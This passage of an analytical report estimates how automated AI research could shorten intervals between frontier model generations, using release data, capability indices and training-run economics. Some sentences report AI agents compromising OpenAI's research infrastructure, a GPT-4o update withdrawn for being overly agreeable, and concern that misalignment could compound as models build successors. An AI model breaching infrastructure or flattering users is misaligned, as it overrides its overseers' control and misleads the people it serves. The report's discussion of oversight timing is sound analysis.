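# Projected intervals between AI model generations under automated AI research

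## How frontier models are made, and what automated research would change

A frontier AI model is one of the most capable general-purpose AI systems of its day. A few companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, build such models, and each regularly replaces its best model with a better one. The generation interval is the calendar time between the same point in two successive generations, such as from one release to the next. Its length depends partly on whether people define a generation by a new name, a new training run, or a fixed increase in computation or capability.

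Human researchers used to do almost all of the work between one generation and the next, but AI systems now do a growing share. Anthropic was developing its systems about twice as fast in late 2026 as a year earlier, according to *Anthropic is reportedly rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* (Scripps News, 2026), a news story on *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) by METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models. If AI systems came to do most of the research, new generations could arrive sooner. How much sooner depends on how much of the interval is spent on research and how much on waiting for training runs or tests to finish.

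### The production cycle

Work on a new model starts with small experiments. A researcher thinks of a change, such as a different network architecture or a better mix of training data, writes the code, trains a small model with the change and checks whether it does better than one without. *Takeoff Forecast* (Kokotajlo and Lifland, 2025), a supplement to the AI 2027 scenario, sketches a typical month at a frontier company. One big training run takes most of the computing power. Several teams share the rest, and each does about one small training run a week, with still smaller runs in between to find bugs. Ideas that work at the smallest scale go on to a larger test, and the ones that keep working end up in the big run.

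The company eventually has to commit to a recipe: the model's size and architecture, the data, the training algorithm, and the amount of computation. This takes a lot of routine work as well as ideas. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) lists writing evaluations to judge changes, building infrastructure to test them at scale, and catching bugs and unsafe behavior during training, and warns that a failure in any one step can hold up the whole loop. The research behind a model can start long before the previous release. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI's chief scientist says AI progress has been surprisingly slow*, OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, described GPT-5.5 as the result of a two-year research effort. OpenAI released several other models during those two years.

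Pre-training is the first and usually the longest stage of training, in which the model learns to predict very large amounts of data. It can't start until the recipe is settled, because a major change of architecture halfway through generally means starting again.

Post-training then turns the pre-trained model into a useful assistant or agent. Much of it is reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts tasks and the training algorithm strengthens whatever behavior scored well. The pre-trained model can be an old one, so a company can release several models for each pre-training run. According to The Decoder, OpenAI built its later reasoning models o1, o3 and o4-mini on GPT-4o. Epoch AI's *AI software progress* attributes GPT-5's relatively low training computation to OpenAI's decision to scale up post-training on a smaller model. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated?* dates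 a speed-up in capabilities to about the time when developers began to use reinforcement learning more heavily. In the same months, models also began to write out their reasoning and developers spent more computation on running them, so it is hard to say how much of the speed-up came from post-training.

A trained model goes through testing, internal use and public release, in roughly that order. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* describes a model moving from sandboxed research environments to closely monitored use inside the company, and then to outside customers. Under OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, risk assessment may also take place during development and after deployment. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* argues that developers should produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run, which would add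 a checkpoint during training. The last round of tests still has to wait for the finished model, and it can expand if the results are worrying. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* describes how OpenAI ran additional evaluations on its model Astra, concluded that Astra had reached the company's "Critical" threshold for cyberattack capability, and therefore required stronger safeguards.

Several of these stages can run at the same time. Experiments for the next model continue while the current one trains, and staff can build post-training tasks for a model before it exists. Staff can also start using a new model, including for research on its successor, while testers are still examining it. When one stage is blocked, the computers can be used for other work. In July 2026 OpenAI discovered that AI agents had compromised its research infrastructure, and it paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on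 the latest models it meant to deploy. In August it added security restrictions on Astra. Over the following week the computing power used for reinforcement learning on Astra-class models fell by a further 59 percent, but increased reinforcement learning on other models offset about 85 percent of the drop.

### Measuring progress

A FLOP is one floating-point operation, such as multiplying two decimal numbers, and the total number of FLOP measures how much computation went into training a model. If 100,000 chips each perform 10^15 operations per second, together they perform 10^20 per second. Running continuously for 100 days (8.64 million seconds), they would perform about 8.6 × 10^26 FLOP.

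Software progress means reaching the same capability with less computation, thanks to better algorithms, data and training methods. If last year's methods needed 10^26 FLOP to reach some test score and this year's need a quarter of that, software has become four times as efficient. Some writers define software progress more broadly. In the 2023 talk *Takeoff speeds presentation at Anthropic*, Davidson includes every source of progress other than computation, such as better prompting and the tools that people build around a model.

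Effective compute is the training computation multiplied by the efficiency gained through software progress. A company that uses three times as many FLOP as last year, with methods four times as efficient, has increased its effective compute by a factor of twelve. METR's *Forecasting the Impacts of AI R&D Acceleration* (2025) used the growth of effective compute to define a "3X acceleration" of AI progress for a panel of forecasters, though some of them still seem to have understood the term differently.

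The progress multiplier is how many times faster software progress is with AI help than with human researchers alone. Kokotajlo and Lifland define it by comparing two versions of the same project, one with AI assistance and one without, neither of which is allowed to add much computing power. If one week with AI yields as much software progress as five weeks without it, the multiplier is 5, and a year's worth of human-only progress takes a little over ten weeks.

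This number leaves out hardware, so it can overstate how much overall progress would speed up. Davidson guessed that software had driven about half of AI progress over the five years before his talk, and Kokotajlo and Lifland use a similar split. If software progress then ran ten times as fast while computing power grew at its old rate, overall progress would speed up by a factor of 0.5 × 10 + 0.5 × 1, or 5.5.

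### The feedback loop

Better AI systems speed up AI research, which then produces better systems sooner. In Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, Marina Favaro and Jack Clark use the term recursive self-improvement for the end point, an AI system that autonomously designs and develops its own successor. Axios' *Anthropic warns AI could soon help build its own successors* (2026) quotes Clark as saying that each version of Claude, Anthropic's model, could then build the next one without human involvement. Anthropic held in June 2026 that this had not happened yet and was not inevitable.

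Whether such a loop speeds up depends on how quickly research gets harder. Suppose a first AI model doubles the speed of software progress, and its successor requires 12 months of human-only research. That research then takes 6 months. If each successor doubles the speed again and the research required stays the same, the next two steps take 3 months and 1.5 months. But if the research required also doubles with each step (12 months, then 24, then 48), every step takes 6 months and nothing accelerates. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, points out that if the current acceleration compounds, a naive extrapolation leads to superintelligence, AI far beyond the best humans at every cognitive task, within a year. That conclusion depends mostly on whether the acceleration does compound. Davidson thought full automation might speed up software progress roughly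 tenfold, but named diminishing returns as one thing that could prevent this.

The effect of automation also depends heavily on whether AI assists researchers or replaces them. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) makes a similar distinction in its thresholds for AI self-improvement. A model meets the "High" threshold if it helps as much as giving every OpenAI researcher a capable mid-career engineering assistant, compared with how they worked in 2024. The "Critical" threshold is fully automated AI research. As of September 2026, OpenAI said it had an automated "research intern" that could carry out well-defined tasks under human direction, while people still set priorities and judged which results to pursue.

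As long as people do part of the work, that part limits the speed of the whole, a constraint known as Amdahl's law. One reader discussing an analysis by Kwa, a METR researcher, of how much code Anthropic's staff produce pointed out that if half of working time goes to tasks other than coding, and the coding is useless without them, even infinitely fast coding can at most double output. At Anthropic, human review of code has already become a bottleneck now that AI writes most of it.

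Kokotajlo and Lifland tried to estimate the speedup in both situations. Their "superhuman coder" implements experiments while human scientists decide which ones to run. They suppose it makes coding about 100 times as fast, but estimate that overall software progress becomes only about 5 times as fast, since experiments still take time to run and people still have to think about the results. Most of the gain comes from using computing power better. A company could, for example, use all its chips for one urgent project at a time, which they guess is worth a factor of 1.5 to 3, or catch bugs before they ruin an experiment.

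Their "superhuman AI researcher" also chooses the experiments. It works 30 times as fast as the best human researcher, and the company can run 30 times as many copies as it has researchers, yet their multiplier is just 25. Computing power is again the limit, because a researcher who thinks 30 times as fast has one thirtieth of the computing power for each hour of thought. All of these figures are uncertain. When they estimated the AI researcher's multiplier factor by factor, as they had for the coder, they got 417, decided it was too high, and relied on small informal surveys instead. They say this suggests that the coder's multiplier of 5 is also too high, although they left out the help the coder would give in choosing experiments, which would make it too low.

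Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* defines a "4x serial labor acceleration" as AI help that a company would value as much as having its employees work four times as fast without AI. (Mythos is an Anthropic model.) These employees would still wait just as long for a given experiment to finish, so progress would speed up by less than four times.

### Why faster research does not shorten the interval in proportion

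The generation interval has three main parts, and some of them overlap:

interval = research time + training time + testing time − overlap

A hypothetical company counts each model from a new pre-training run as a generation and measures the interval from release to release. It needs 8 months of research to develop a recipe, 4 months to train the model and 2 months to test it. Testing begins a month before training ends, and research on the next model begins as soon as training ends, with a month of testing left. These two one-month overlaps reduce the 14-month total to an interval of 12 months. In the automated case, AI speeds up the research and everything else stays the same.

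| Months | Research | Training | Testing | Overlap | Interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human researchers | 8 | 4 | 2 | 2 | 12 |
| Research ten times as fast | 0.8 | 4 | 2 | 2 | 4.8 |
| Instant research | 0 | 4 | 2 | 2 | 4 |

Making research ten times as fast would make the interval 2.5 times shorter. Even with instant research, the interval would be 4 months, because the cluster would already be training one model after another without a break. To cut the interval tenfold, to 1.2 months, the company would have to shorten training and testing too. A two-week safety pause like OpenAI's would add half a month to any interval in the table.

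The company could also do all the research for the next model while the current one is training. The longest stage then determines the interval between models. With human researchers, that is the 8 months of research. If research were ten times as fast, it would be the 4 months of training, so the interval would only halve. The drawback is that research done during a training run can't use the model still being trained, so an older and weaker AI does the work.

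Research continues during a long training run, however. In those 4 months, researchers working at ten times the old speed do what used to take 40 months, and all of that work is available for the next training recipe. Generations could therefore come only somewhat more often and still differ from each other much more than they used to.

The interval matters for safety because it limits how long anyone can examine a model before that model helps to build its successor. One sign of having reached OpenAI's "Critical" threshold would be a generational improvement, such as the one from o1 to o3, in a fifth of the time it took in 2024 (as little as four weeks), sustained for several months. OpenAI was concerned that new capabilities and risks could then emerge faster than its oversight practices could identify them. Anthropic worries that the occasional misalignment in today's models, meaning behavior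 that their developers did not intend, could compound as models build their successors. In the invented company, the time for examination shrinks faster than the interval does. The time between the end of one model's training and the start of the next training run falls from 8 months with human researchers to about 24 days when research is ten times as fast. Testers can keep working after the next run starts, and the company can always stop that run, but the earlier model will already have helped to write the recipe for it.

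## What counts as a new model generation

Between GPT-5 in August 2025 and GPT-6 in September 2026, OpenAI released a model with a new version number every eight weeks on average. If only whole-number versions count, the interval was almost 13 months. At least five criteria could define a new generation: a new name or version number, a new pre-training run, a fixed step in effective compute, a fixed step in measured capability, or a legal or policy test of whether a model is new enough to need fresh scrutiny.

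### Names and version numbers

Counting model names is the easiest method, because developers publish names and release dates. But developers choose the names, partly for marketing reasons, and a later model can have a lower number. OpenAI's *Model Release Notes* show that GPT-4.5 was released in February 2025 and GPT-4.1 in April, while a separate line of reasoning models went from o1 to o3.

A new whole number in a model's name doesn't guarantee a big step on every measure. OpenAI's launch page, *GPT-6 Astra*, presents the model as a new generation of intelligence but gives it 61.2 points on the Intelligence Index, a combined score from many tests, against 60.9 for GPT-5.6 Sol eight weeks earlier. The gap was much larger on other tests. Astra scored 99.9 percent on ARC-AGI-3, which puts models in unfamiliar environments, and Sol scored 17.8 percent, although OpenAI changed two settings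 for Astra's run. On Terminal-Bench Science, Astra scored 64.6 percent and Sol 22.4 percent. Judged by the Intelligence Index alone, GPT-5.5 would seem the bigger step, even though it was nominally a minor update. It took the lead by 3 points in April, according to Artificial Analysis (2026), the testing firm that publishes the index.

The name can also stay the same while the model changes. OpenAI released at least six updates to GPT-4o between August 2024 and April 2025, and described the August update as "not a new frontier-class model". The January 2025 update moved the training data cutoff from November 2023 to June 2024. OpenAI withdrew the last update within days because the model had become too agreeable. Since March 2026, Google has redirected requests for Gemini 3 Pro Preview to Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview, so a program can switch models without anyone editing it.

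### New pre-training runs

A stricter rule counts a new generation only when a developer does a new pre-training run, so all models built on one pre-trained model belong to the same generation. GPT-4o and the models built on it, o1, o3 and o4-mini, would then be a single generation. This rule suits questions about training time.

It also filters out many recent releases. Shayne Longpre, a researcher at MIT, says in Fast Company Middle East's *New AI models are losing their edge almost immediately* that companies now release variants of their models every week or two, which he compares to software patches.

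The main problem is that outsiders often can't tell which pre-trained model a release uses. But OpenAI's notes say that o3-pro uses the same underlying model as o3, and they partly attribute GPT-4.5 to larger-scale pre-training. GPT-6 Astra came out of OpenAI's largest training run so far, on more than 100,000 GPUs in Texas, according to Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026). The launch page also mentions bold choices in pre-training, so Astra almost certainly had a new pre-training run. GPT-5.5 is less clear. Brockman described it as the result of two years of research, which would fit a new run but doesn't establish one.

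There is no agreed rule for how much extra training makes a pre-trained model a new one. OpenAI, for example, presumably added seven months of newer data to GPT-4o by training the existing model further.

### Steps in effective compute

A generation could instead be a fixed increase in effective compute, for example tenfold. This is convenient for forecasting. Most takeoff models project a rate of progress and contain no releases, but anyone can convert a rate into steps. If training computation grows by a factor C each year and software efficiency by a factor S, then

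months per tenfold step = 12 / (log₁₀ C + log₁₀ S)

Epoch AI estimates that GPT-4 took 2.1 × 10^25 FLOP to train and GPT-5 took 6.6 × 10^25, and labels the second figure speculative. Training computation therefore grew by a factor of 3.1 in 29 months, which makes C about 1.6. The larger uncertainty is in S:

| Yearly growth in software efficiency (S) | Months per tenfold step |
|---|---|
| 2 times | 24 |
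| 3 times | 17.5 |
| 10 times | 10 |

So the same two models give an interval of anywhere from 10 to 24 months, depending on a growth rate that nobody observes directly.

Leaving out software efficiency would avoid this problem, but ranking models by raw computation would be misleading, because GPT-5 would look like a step backwards from xAI's Grok 4. Epoch AI estimates that Grok 4 took 5 × 10^26 FLOP to train, more than seven times its figure for GPT-5, though this estimate is also speculative. Yet Grok 4, released only a month before GPT-5, did slightly worse on Epoch's overall measure of capability.

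### Steps in measured capability

Capability itself is closer to what most people care about, and the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) is one way to measure it. Epoch AI fits one statistical model to many AI models' scores on many benchmarks to estimate each AI model's capability and each benchmark's difficulty. This makes it possible to compare AI models tested on different benchmarks. Epoch set the scale arbitrarily by assigning 130 to Claude 3.5 Sonnet and 150 to GPT-5, so only differences between scores are meaningful. In theory, a 10-point gain should be equally impressive anywhere on the scale.

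GPT-5.5 scored about 8 points higher than GPT-5 on Epoch's index, so 8 points is a reasonable size for a generation. When Epoch launched the index, 5 points corresponded roughly to a doubling of METR's time horizon, the length of task (measured in human working time) that a model can complete. If that still holds, an 8-point gain roughly triples the time horizon (2^(8/5) ≈ 3).

Epoch AI finds that the best reasoning models have gained 14 points a year since September 2024, compared with 6 points a year for the best non-reasoning models. An 8-point step takes just under seven months at the faster rate and 16 months at the slower one. These intervals describe the best model across all companies, so successive steps can come from different developers.

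An 8-point step is not much larger than the measurement error, though. The 90 percent interval around GPT-5.5's score is 5 points wide. Epoch also refits the whole index when new results come in, which can move the score of a model that hasn't changed. GPT-5.1 scored 149.6 in the data Epoch used in September 2026 and is listed at 151 on Epoch AI's *GPT-5.1* page. Developers can also optimize their models for popular benchmarks, and a specialized model can score low even if it is very good in its own field.

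### Legal and policy tests

Regulators need to know when a developer's duties start again. The European Commission's July 2025 guidelines on general-purpose AI models come close to the pre-training rule. A model's life cycle begins with its large pre-training run, and any later changes by the same provider, even after release, count as part of the same model. Another company that modifies the model takes on a provider's duties if the modification uses more than a third of the original training computation. For GPT-5, on Epoch's estimate, a third would be 2.2 × 10^25 FLOP, slightly more than was used to train GPT-4.

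California's SB 53, also from 2025, requires a transparency report when a developer deploys a new frontier model or a "substantially modified" version of an existing one. The law does not define "substantially modified", so developers have to use their own judgment. It defines a frontier model as one trained with more than 10^26 operations, including later fine-tuning. If Epoch's speculative estimate is right, GPT-5 was trained with less than that, so a completely new model trained with the same amount of compute would not be a frontier model under the law either.

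An older version of Anthropic's safety policy, from October 2024, called for a new comprehensive assessment when a model had gained at least a fourfold increase in effective compute in risky domains, or when six months of fine-tuning and similar improvements had accumulated. At a steady rate, a fourfold step takes 60 percent as long as a tenfold one. In the middle row of the table above, where software efficiency triples every year, a fourfold step would take 10.5 months, so the six-month limit would usually trigger the assessment first. The time limit also covers a long series of updates that are each too small to count.

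### Three hard cases

Point releases, small versions and constantly updated models are where the criteria disagree most.

| Criterion | Point release on a shared base model | Small, distilled version | Model whose weights change daily |
|---|---|---|---|
| New name or number | New generation | New generation if every name counts | No new generation until the developer renames it |
| New pre-training run | Same generation | Depends on whether it had its own run | Same generation indefinitely |
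| Tenfold effective compute | Rarely a new generation | Not a new generation | New generation at each tenfold increase |
| 8 ECI points | New only if it gains 8 points | New only if it beats the old flagship by 8 points | New generation whenever a tested snapshot has gained 8 points |
| EU guidelines | Same model | Depends on whether it had its own run | Same model indefinitely |
| SB 53 | Depends on whether the change is substantial | Covered only above 10^26 operations | Unclear on which day the changes become substantial |

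Distillation means training a small model on the outputs of a larger one. The small model usually comes out with or after the larger one and is cheaper to run but less capable. GPT-5 mini and GPT-5 nano came out on the same day as GPT-5 and scored 4 and 9 points lower, so it would be odd to count them as the next two generations. But seven months later, GPT-5.4 mini almost matched the original GPT-5, with 149.3 points. A small model can therefore make similar capability cheaper without surpassing the best models available.

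Distillation also makes effective compute harder to measure. OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b took less than a quarter as much computation to train as GPT-4, by Epoch's estimates, and scored about 15 points higher. Better methods explain some of this. But if gpt-oss-120b learned from a larger model's outputs, the estimate for gpt-oss-120b leaves out the computation used to train that larger model.

Two models can also have the same version number and differ by more than a generation. GPT-5.5 Instant, a fast model for everyday chat, scored 15 points below GPT-5.5.

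AI 2027 describes a model, Agent-2, that never finishes training. Daily updates of this kind are mostly hypothetical for now, although GPT-4o was changed frequently. If a new generation required a new name or pre-training run, a continuously trained model would count as one generation for years, however much it improved. A generation could still be defined as a set increase in effective compute or capability, provided that somebody regularly saves a copy of the model and tests it. The interval would then be the time that increase takes, since there would be no separate releases to measure between.

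### OpenAI's releases since GPT-4

OpenAI has the longest series of numbered models, so its releases are a good test of how much the criterion matters. Many of the dates below come from its release notes, and those for GPT-4, GPT-5, GPT-5.1, GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.5 come from Epoch AI's table of models. GPT-6 Astra came out on September 3, 2026. The dates for GPT-6.1 and GPT-6.2 come from Releasebot's *OpenAI Models Updates & Release Notes*, which copies the company's announcements.

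| Criterion | Models that count | Intervals in days |
|---|---|---|
| New whole number | GPT-4 (March 14, 2023), GPT-5 (August 7, 2025), GPT-6 (September 3, 2026) | 877, 392 |
| Any new number since GPT-5 | GPT-5, 5.1, 5.2, 5.3, 5.4, 5.5, 5.6, 6, 6.1, 6.2 | 98, 28, 56, 28, 49, 77, 56, 53, 22 |
| New pre-training run, clearest cases only | GPT-4, GPT-4.5 (February 27, 2025), GPT-6 | 716, 553 |
| At least 8 ECI points above the last model that counted | GPT-4, o1-mini (September 12, 2024), o3 (April 16, 2025), GPT-5.2 Pro (December 11, 2025) | 548, 216, 239 |

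The second interval between whole-number versions was less than half as long as the first, but two intervals are weak evidence of a trend. Point releases give more data and show no clear speed-up since GPT-5. The first four intervals average 52 days and the last five average 51. These intervals also depend on which models OpenAI gives a new number. GPT-5.3 started as a coding model, GPT-5.3-Codex. GPT-6.1 is in the table because of GPT-6.1 Terra, whose price per input token is a tenth of Astra's at launch. Without it, the last two intervals become one of 75 days.

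The pre-training row is the least certain. It lists only the models for which OpenAI pointed to a larger or new training effort, and gives an average interval of 21 months. GPT-4o, GPT-5 and GPT-5.5 may each have had a new pre-training run too. If all three did, the average falls to just over 8 months, so the estimate of how often OpenAI pre-trains a new flagship is uncertain by a factor of two and a half.

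The ECI row looks more objective, but its last entry is uncertain. GPT-5.2 Pro scored 8.01 points above o3, barely passing the 8-point threshold. In another of Epoch's data sets it falls short, and the next generation begins eight weeks later with GPT-5.3 Codex. GPT-5.2 Pro is also a version of GPT-5.2 that uses more computation per answer, and some people would not count that as a new generation. The general pattern holds despite these problems. OpenAI took 18 months to gain 8 points after GPT-4, and around 7 to 10 months for each 8-point gain after that.

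The meaning of a forecast of "one generation a month" therefore depends on how a generation is defined. OpenAI has already come close to that pace in version numbers, with two intervals of 28 days and one of 22. If a generation is instead a gain of 8 ECI points, the forecast would require 96 points a year, almost seven times the trend since September 2024.

### Google's small models and its flagship

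Google's releases show how frequent launches in one model series can obscure a slower series. *Google shipped four Gemini Flash models in 106 days* (Shao, 2026) describes releases in the company's line of small, cheap models. Google's developer changelog confirms the dates: Gemini 3.5 Flash on May 19, 3.6 on July 21, 3.7 on August 13 and 3.8 on September 2. The intervals shrank from 63 days to 23 and then 20.

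Flagship releases stalled over the same months. The changelog lists no new Pro or other flagship model between Gemini 3.1 Pro on February 19 and Gemini 4 Argon on October 13, a gap of 236 days. Google had expected to release Gemini 3.5 Pro in June but, according to Wall Street Journal reporting cited by Shao, discarded internal candidates because they did not improve enough on Flash. Flash models take less computing power to modify, so several teams can try different approaches at once. Even for Flash, a new version number did not always mean a better score, as Gemini 3.6 Flash scored 154.1 on the ECI and Gemini 3.5 Flash scored 154.4.

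Google's flagship line then sped up too. Artificial Analysis (2026) described Google as accelerating its release cadence with Gemini 4 Neon, which it counted as the company's fourth model in seven weeks. General availability dates span an even shorter period of 36 days. Argon became generally available on October 13, and Google Cloud's *Gemini Enterprise Agent Platform release notes* give November 10 for Gemini 4 Carbon, November 12 for Hydrogen and November 18 for Neon. The interval between models also depends on which date is counted as the release. Carbon followed Argon by 28 days if measured to general availability, or by 15 days if measured to October 28, when selected users got access.

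If we count by whole version numbers, the four models are one generation, which arrived 329 days after Gemini 3 Pro. They may also share a pre-training run. Aragon Research's *Google Teases Gemini 4 after Record Q2* reported that Gemini 4 was still in pre-training when Google announced its second-quarter results, and that the company planned to release new models and updates almost monthly. If the four models do share a run, much of the release pace comes from turning one large run into several products. Even so, Carbon scored nine points above Argon on the Intelligence Index, a far larger gap than the 0.3 points between GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-6 Astra.

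### Why industry-wide counts mislead

Counting releases across the whole industry gives the most dramatic numbers. In *The Release Clock*, the blogger Segreto (2026) counted 67 flagship releases from seven developers. The average gap between releases was 38 days in 2023, 29 in 2024, 14 in 2025 and 8 in the first half of 2026. If that trend continued, a new frontier model would come out every day by about 2029.

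Most of this comes from adding developers together. If one company releases a model every 60 days and seven others join at the same pace, a new model appears every 7.5 days, although no company has become faster. Segreto makes this point too, and adds that companies can switch from rare flagships to frequent smaller updates only once. Another halving would need a different cause, such as shorter training runs or automated research.

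Intervals within a company are more informative, but they can mix several product lines. Segreto's averages for Anthropic are 116 days in 2024, 55 in 2025 and 29 in 2026. Epoch AI's release dates give almost the same averages if models of different sizes are counted together. Leaving out Haiku 4.5, a small model, raises the 2025 average from 55 to 68 days. The 2026 average combines the Opus, Sonnet and Fable lines. From Opus 4.6 in February to Opus 5 in July, new Opus versions came 56 days apart on average, down from 93 days in 2025 but still about twice the 29-day average for the combined lines. Segreto's 2026 average for OpenAI is 35 days, while the numbered releases from GPT-5.3 to GPT-5.6 average 51 days apart, probably because Segreto includes more variants.

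Counting variants separately inflates the total further. Epoch's table lists 41 models from the first half of 2026. Eight are OpenAI's, but they have only three version numbers among them. Four of the eight are GPT-5.4 models: the standard model, Pro, mini and nano.

Only four of these 41 releases set a new record on the ECI: GPT-5.3 Codex, GPT-5.4 Pro, GPT-5.5 Pro and Claude Fable 5. The investor Tunguz found a similar pattern with the Intelligence Index. Major developers released about 20 models a month from November 2025, with no upward trend, while the best score rose by at least 3 points about every three and a half months. Jumps of that size are rarer on the ECI. Twelve models broke its record between o1-mini in September 2024 and June 2026, one every 53 days on average, but only o1 and GPT-5.5 Pro raised it by 3 points or more.

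## Why developers do not train one model for years

If a generation begins with a new pre-training run, the interval between generations depends partly on how long each run lasts. A cluster that spends two years on one model performs eight times as many operations as it would in three months, but the finished model is built with two-year-old methods. A competitor that started much later, with newer chips and better methods, could finish on the same day with a better model.

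*The longest training run* (Sevilla, Besiroglu and colleagues, 2022) turns this opportunity cost into a formula for the longest run that makes economic sense. That limit gets shorter as research advances faster, so the formula also gives a rough idea of how automated research would change training times.

### Starting early or starting late

Suppose a company has a fixed budget and wants the best model it can get by a deadline, T. It buys its chips at time S and trains on them until the deadline, so the run lasts T − S. H(S) is the computing power that a dollar buys at time S, and it grows at a constant rate g_H. Each dollar then yields a total computation of

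F = H(S) × (T − S)

An early start makes the run longer, and a late start makes the chips better. Waiting one more day costs a 1,000-day run only a thousandth of its training time, but it costs a 10-day run a tenth. The improvement in chips over that day is the same in both cases. So a company planning a very long run gains by waiting, and a company planning a very short one gains by starting sooner. The two effects balance where the derivative of F, which is H(S) × [g_H (T − S) − 1], equals zero:

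T − S = 1 / g_H

These are continuous rates, so if hardware gets G times better in a year, g_H is ln G. In 2022 Sevilla and colleagues estimated g_H at 0.281 a year, which means that computing power per dollar doubles about every two and a half years. If only hardware improved, the best length for a training run would be 3.6 years.

Software is what rules this out. A company that settles its recipe on the day the run starts gets better algorithms by waiting, as well as better chips. With software improving at a rate g_S, the two rates add up:

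T − S = 1 / (g_H + g_S)

The 2022 estimate of g_S was 0.541 a year, based on a 44-fold gain in efficiency measured over seven years in computer vision. This estimate shortened the optimal length of a training run to 1.2 years. Sevilla and colleagues suspected that some kinds of software progress were faster, which would shorten it further.

The optimal training run lasts exactly as long as hardware and software together take to improve by a factor of e, about 2.7. A new run started when that one ends would therefore get about 2.7 times as much out of each dollar and each day of training. This holds at any rate of progress.

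### Growing budgets and chips added mid-run

Training budgets have also been growing, at g_I = 1.03 a year in the 2022 figures, much faster than hardware improved. If the company has to buy all its chips at the start, waiting also gives it a bigger budget, so g_I is added to the sum in the denominator. The best run then lasts 9.1 months without software progress and 6.5 months with it. The original article gave about 2.5 months for the second case because of a calculation error, corrected in 2023.

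A company can also pause a run, save the model and resume on more chips, so starting early doesn't prevent it from spending later funds on the same run. If software doesn't improve, budget growth then has no effect on the best run length, which is again 3.6 years.

In May 2026 Sevilla and colleagues added the case in which chips can join mid-run and software also improves. The company can replace its hardware but is stuck with the old recipe. Since its stock of chips keeps growing, much of the computation takes place late in the run, when the recipe is most out of date. That makes waiting more attractive than it would be with a constant budget. The best length L now satisfies

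(1 + g_S / (g_I + g_H)) × g_H L + g_S g_I / (g_I + g_H)² × (e^((g_I + g_H) L) − 1) = 1

This has to be solved numerically, and with the 2022 growth rates the answer is 10.2 months.

| What grows or improves | Chips added mid-run | Best run length, 2022 rates |
|---|---|---|
| Hardware | No | 3.6 years |
| Hardware and budget | Yes | 3.6 years |
| Hardware and software | No | 1.2 years |
| Hardware, software and budget | Yes | 10.2 months |
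| Hardware and budget | No | 9.1 months |
| Hardware, software and budget | No | 6.5 months |

### The 2025 update

Epoch AI redid the calculation in July 2025 with newer growth rates. It estimated software progress at a factor of 3 per year (90 percent interval 2 to 6) and hardware progress at a factor of 1.35 per year (1.25 to 1.47). So g_S is ln 3, or 1.10, and g_H is ln 1.35, or 0.30. The best run lasts 1 / (1.10 + 0.30) years, or 8.6 months, with a 90 percent interval of 6.1 to 14.2 months.

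This version leaves out growing budgets, on the grounds that developers can now add chips mid-run with some engineering effort. But the case from May 2026 suggests that budgets still matter. Epoch AI's *Trends in AI* (2026) shows training costs rising 3.5-fold a year. Using that figure in the longer equation, with the 2025 rates for software and hardware, gives about 6.4 months. The same dashboard's higher figure for hardware, 1.49 times a year, only reduces the simple formula's result from 8.6 months to 8.0.

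A training run can also be somewhat shorter or longer than the optimum with little loss. The next table uses the 2025 rates and the simple formula to compare runs that cost the same and end on the same day.

| Run length | Effective compute, as a share of the maximum |
|---|---|
| 1 month | 28% |
| 3 months | 67% |
| 6 months | 94% |
| 8.6 months | 100% |
| 12 months | 94% |
| 2 years | 46% |
| 4 years | 6% |

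A company loses little by training for 6 or 12 months instead of 8.6, and even a three-month run gets two thirds of the maximum, but a four-year run falls far short of it. The formula therefore works better as a limit than as a prediction. It gives a developer a strong reason not to train for years, but only a weak reason to choose eight months over five.

The rate of software progress is by far the most uncertain input. *The Price of Progress* (2025) also estimates it at about 3x a year, based on the falling price of running open models. But Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* (February 2026) includes post-training and gives a best guess of about 10x a year, with an 80 percent interval of 2x to 50x. If hardware still improves 1.35x a year, the best training run lasts 4.6 months at 10x, 12 months at 2x, and 2.8 months at 50x.

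*Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year*, from MIRI, a nonprofit that works on the risks of advanced AI, gives a higher figure. At 60 times a year, the optimal training run would last 2.7 months. But that estimate tracks how quickly the compute needed to match an existing model's capability falls, and matching a capability may be easier than improving the training methods for the best model. At the pace of progress in these estimates, a limit of roughly three months to a year on training runs seems reasonable.

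### How long training runs last

Faster hardware has not shortened frontier training runs. GPT-3 took two weeks to train in 2020, and Epoch AI calculates that xAI's Colossus supercomputer could repeat the run in under two hours. Developers have used the extra computing power to train bigger models, and have trained them for longer.

The best data on this, also from Epoch AI's 2025 update, cover 38 language models released after 2020, each among the five largest by training computation when it came out. Their training time grew by a factor of 1.4 a year (90 percent interval 1.3 to 1.5). At that rate, frontier runs would last about seven and a half months by December 2026 and reach the 8.6-month limit around May 2027 (interval August 2025 to September 2029).

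Longer training runs account for about a third of the growth in training computation since 2018. If computation is growing 5-fold a year and longer runs contribute a factor of 1.4, growth would slow to about 3.6-fold a year once runs stopped getting longer, unless developers added chips faster to compensate.

The trend may not have continued. In *AI doesn't need giant supercomputers after all*, Lockwood (2026) looked at data from a couple of dozen production training runs and found that developers now seem to prefer runs of hours or days to runs of weeks or months. Lockwood, who used to work on large training clusters at Microsoft, gives two reasons. Someone has to watch a big run around the clock, which is exhausting if it goes on for months. A run can also go wrong beyond repair, and it is much better to find that out after hours than after weeks.

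This evidence is weaker than it may seem. Lockwood now works for the technology vendor VAST, describes the talk as partly extrapolation and opinion, and doesn't say whose runs these were. The runs also involved moderately sized models, so they may be a poor guide to training a model like GPT-6 Astra.

Smaller developers sometimes publish exact figures. *EngGPT2* (2026) reports about 23 days of pre-training on up to 512 GPUs, then 20 hours of training on long texts and a week of further training on fewer machines. But the pre-training took 5.5 × 10^22 FLOP, less than a thousandth of Epoch's estimate for GPT-5. *What Carries Forward?* (2026), a paper on what developers disclose about pre-training, includes the duration of the final run among its indicators. Public data don't currently show whether the largest runs take two months or eight, so disclosing this duration would help a great deal.

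### Whether developers really choose this way

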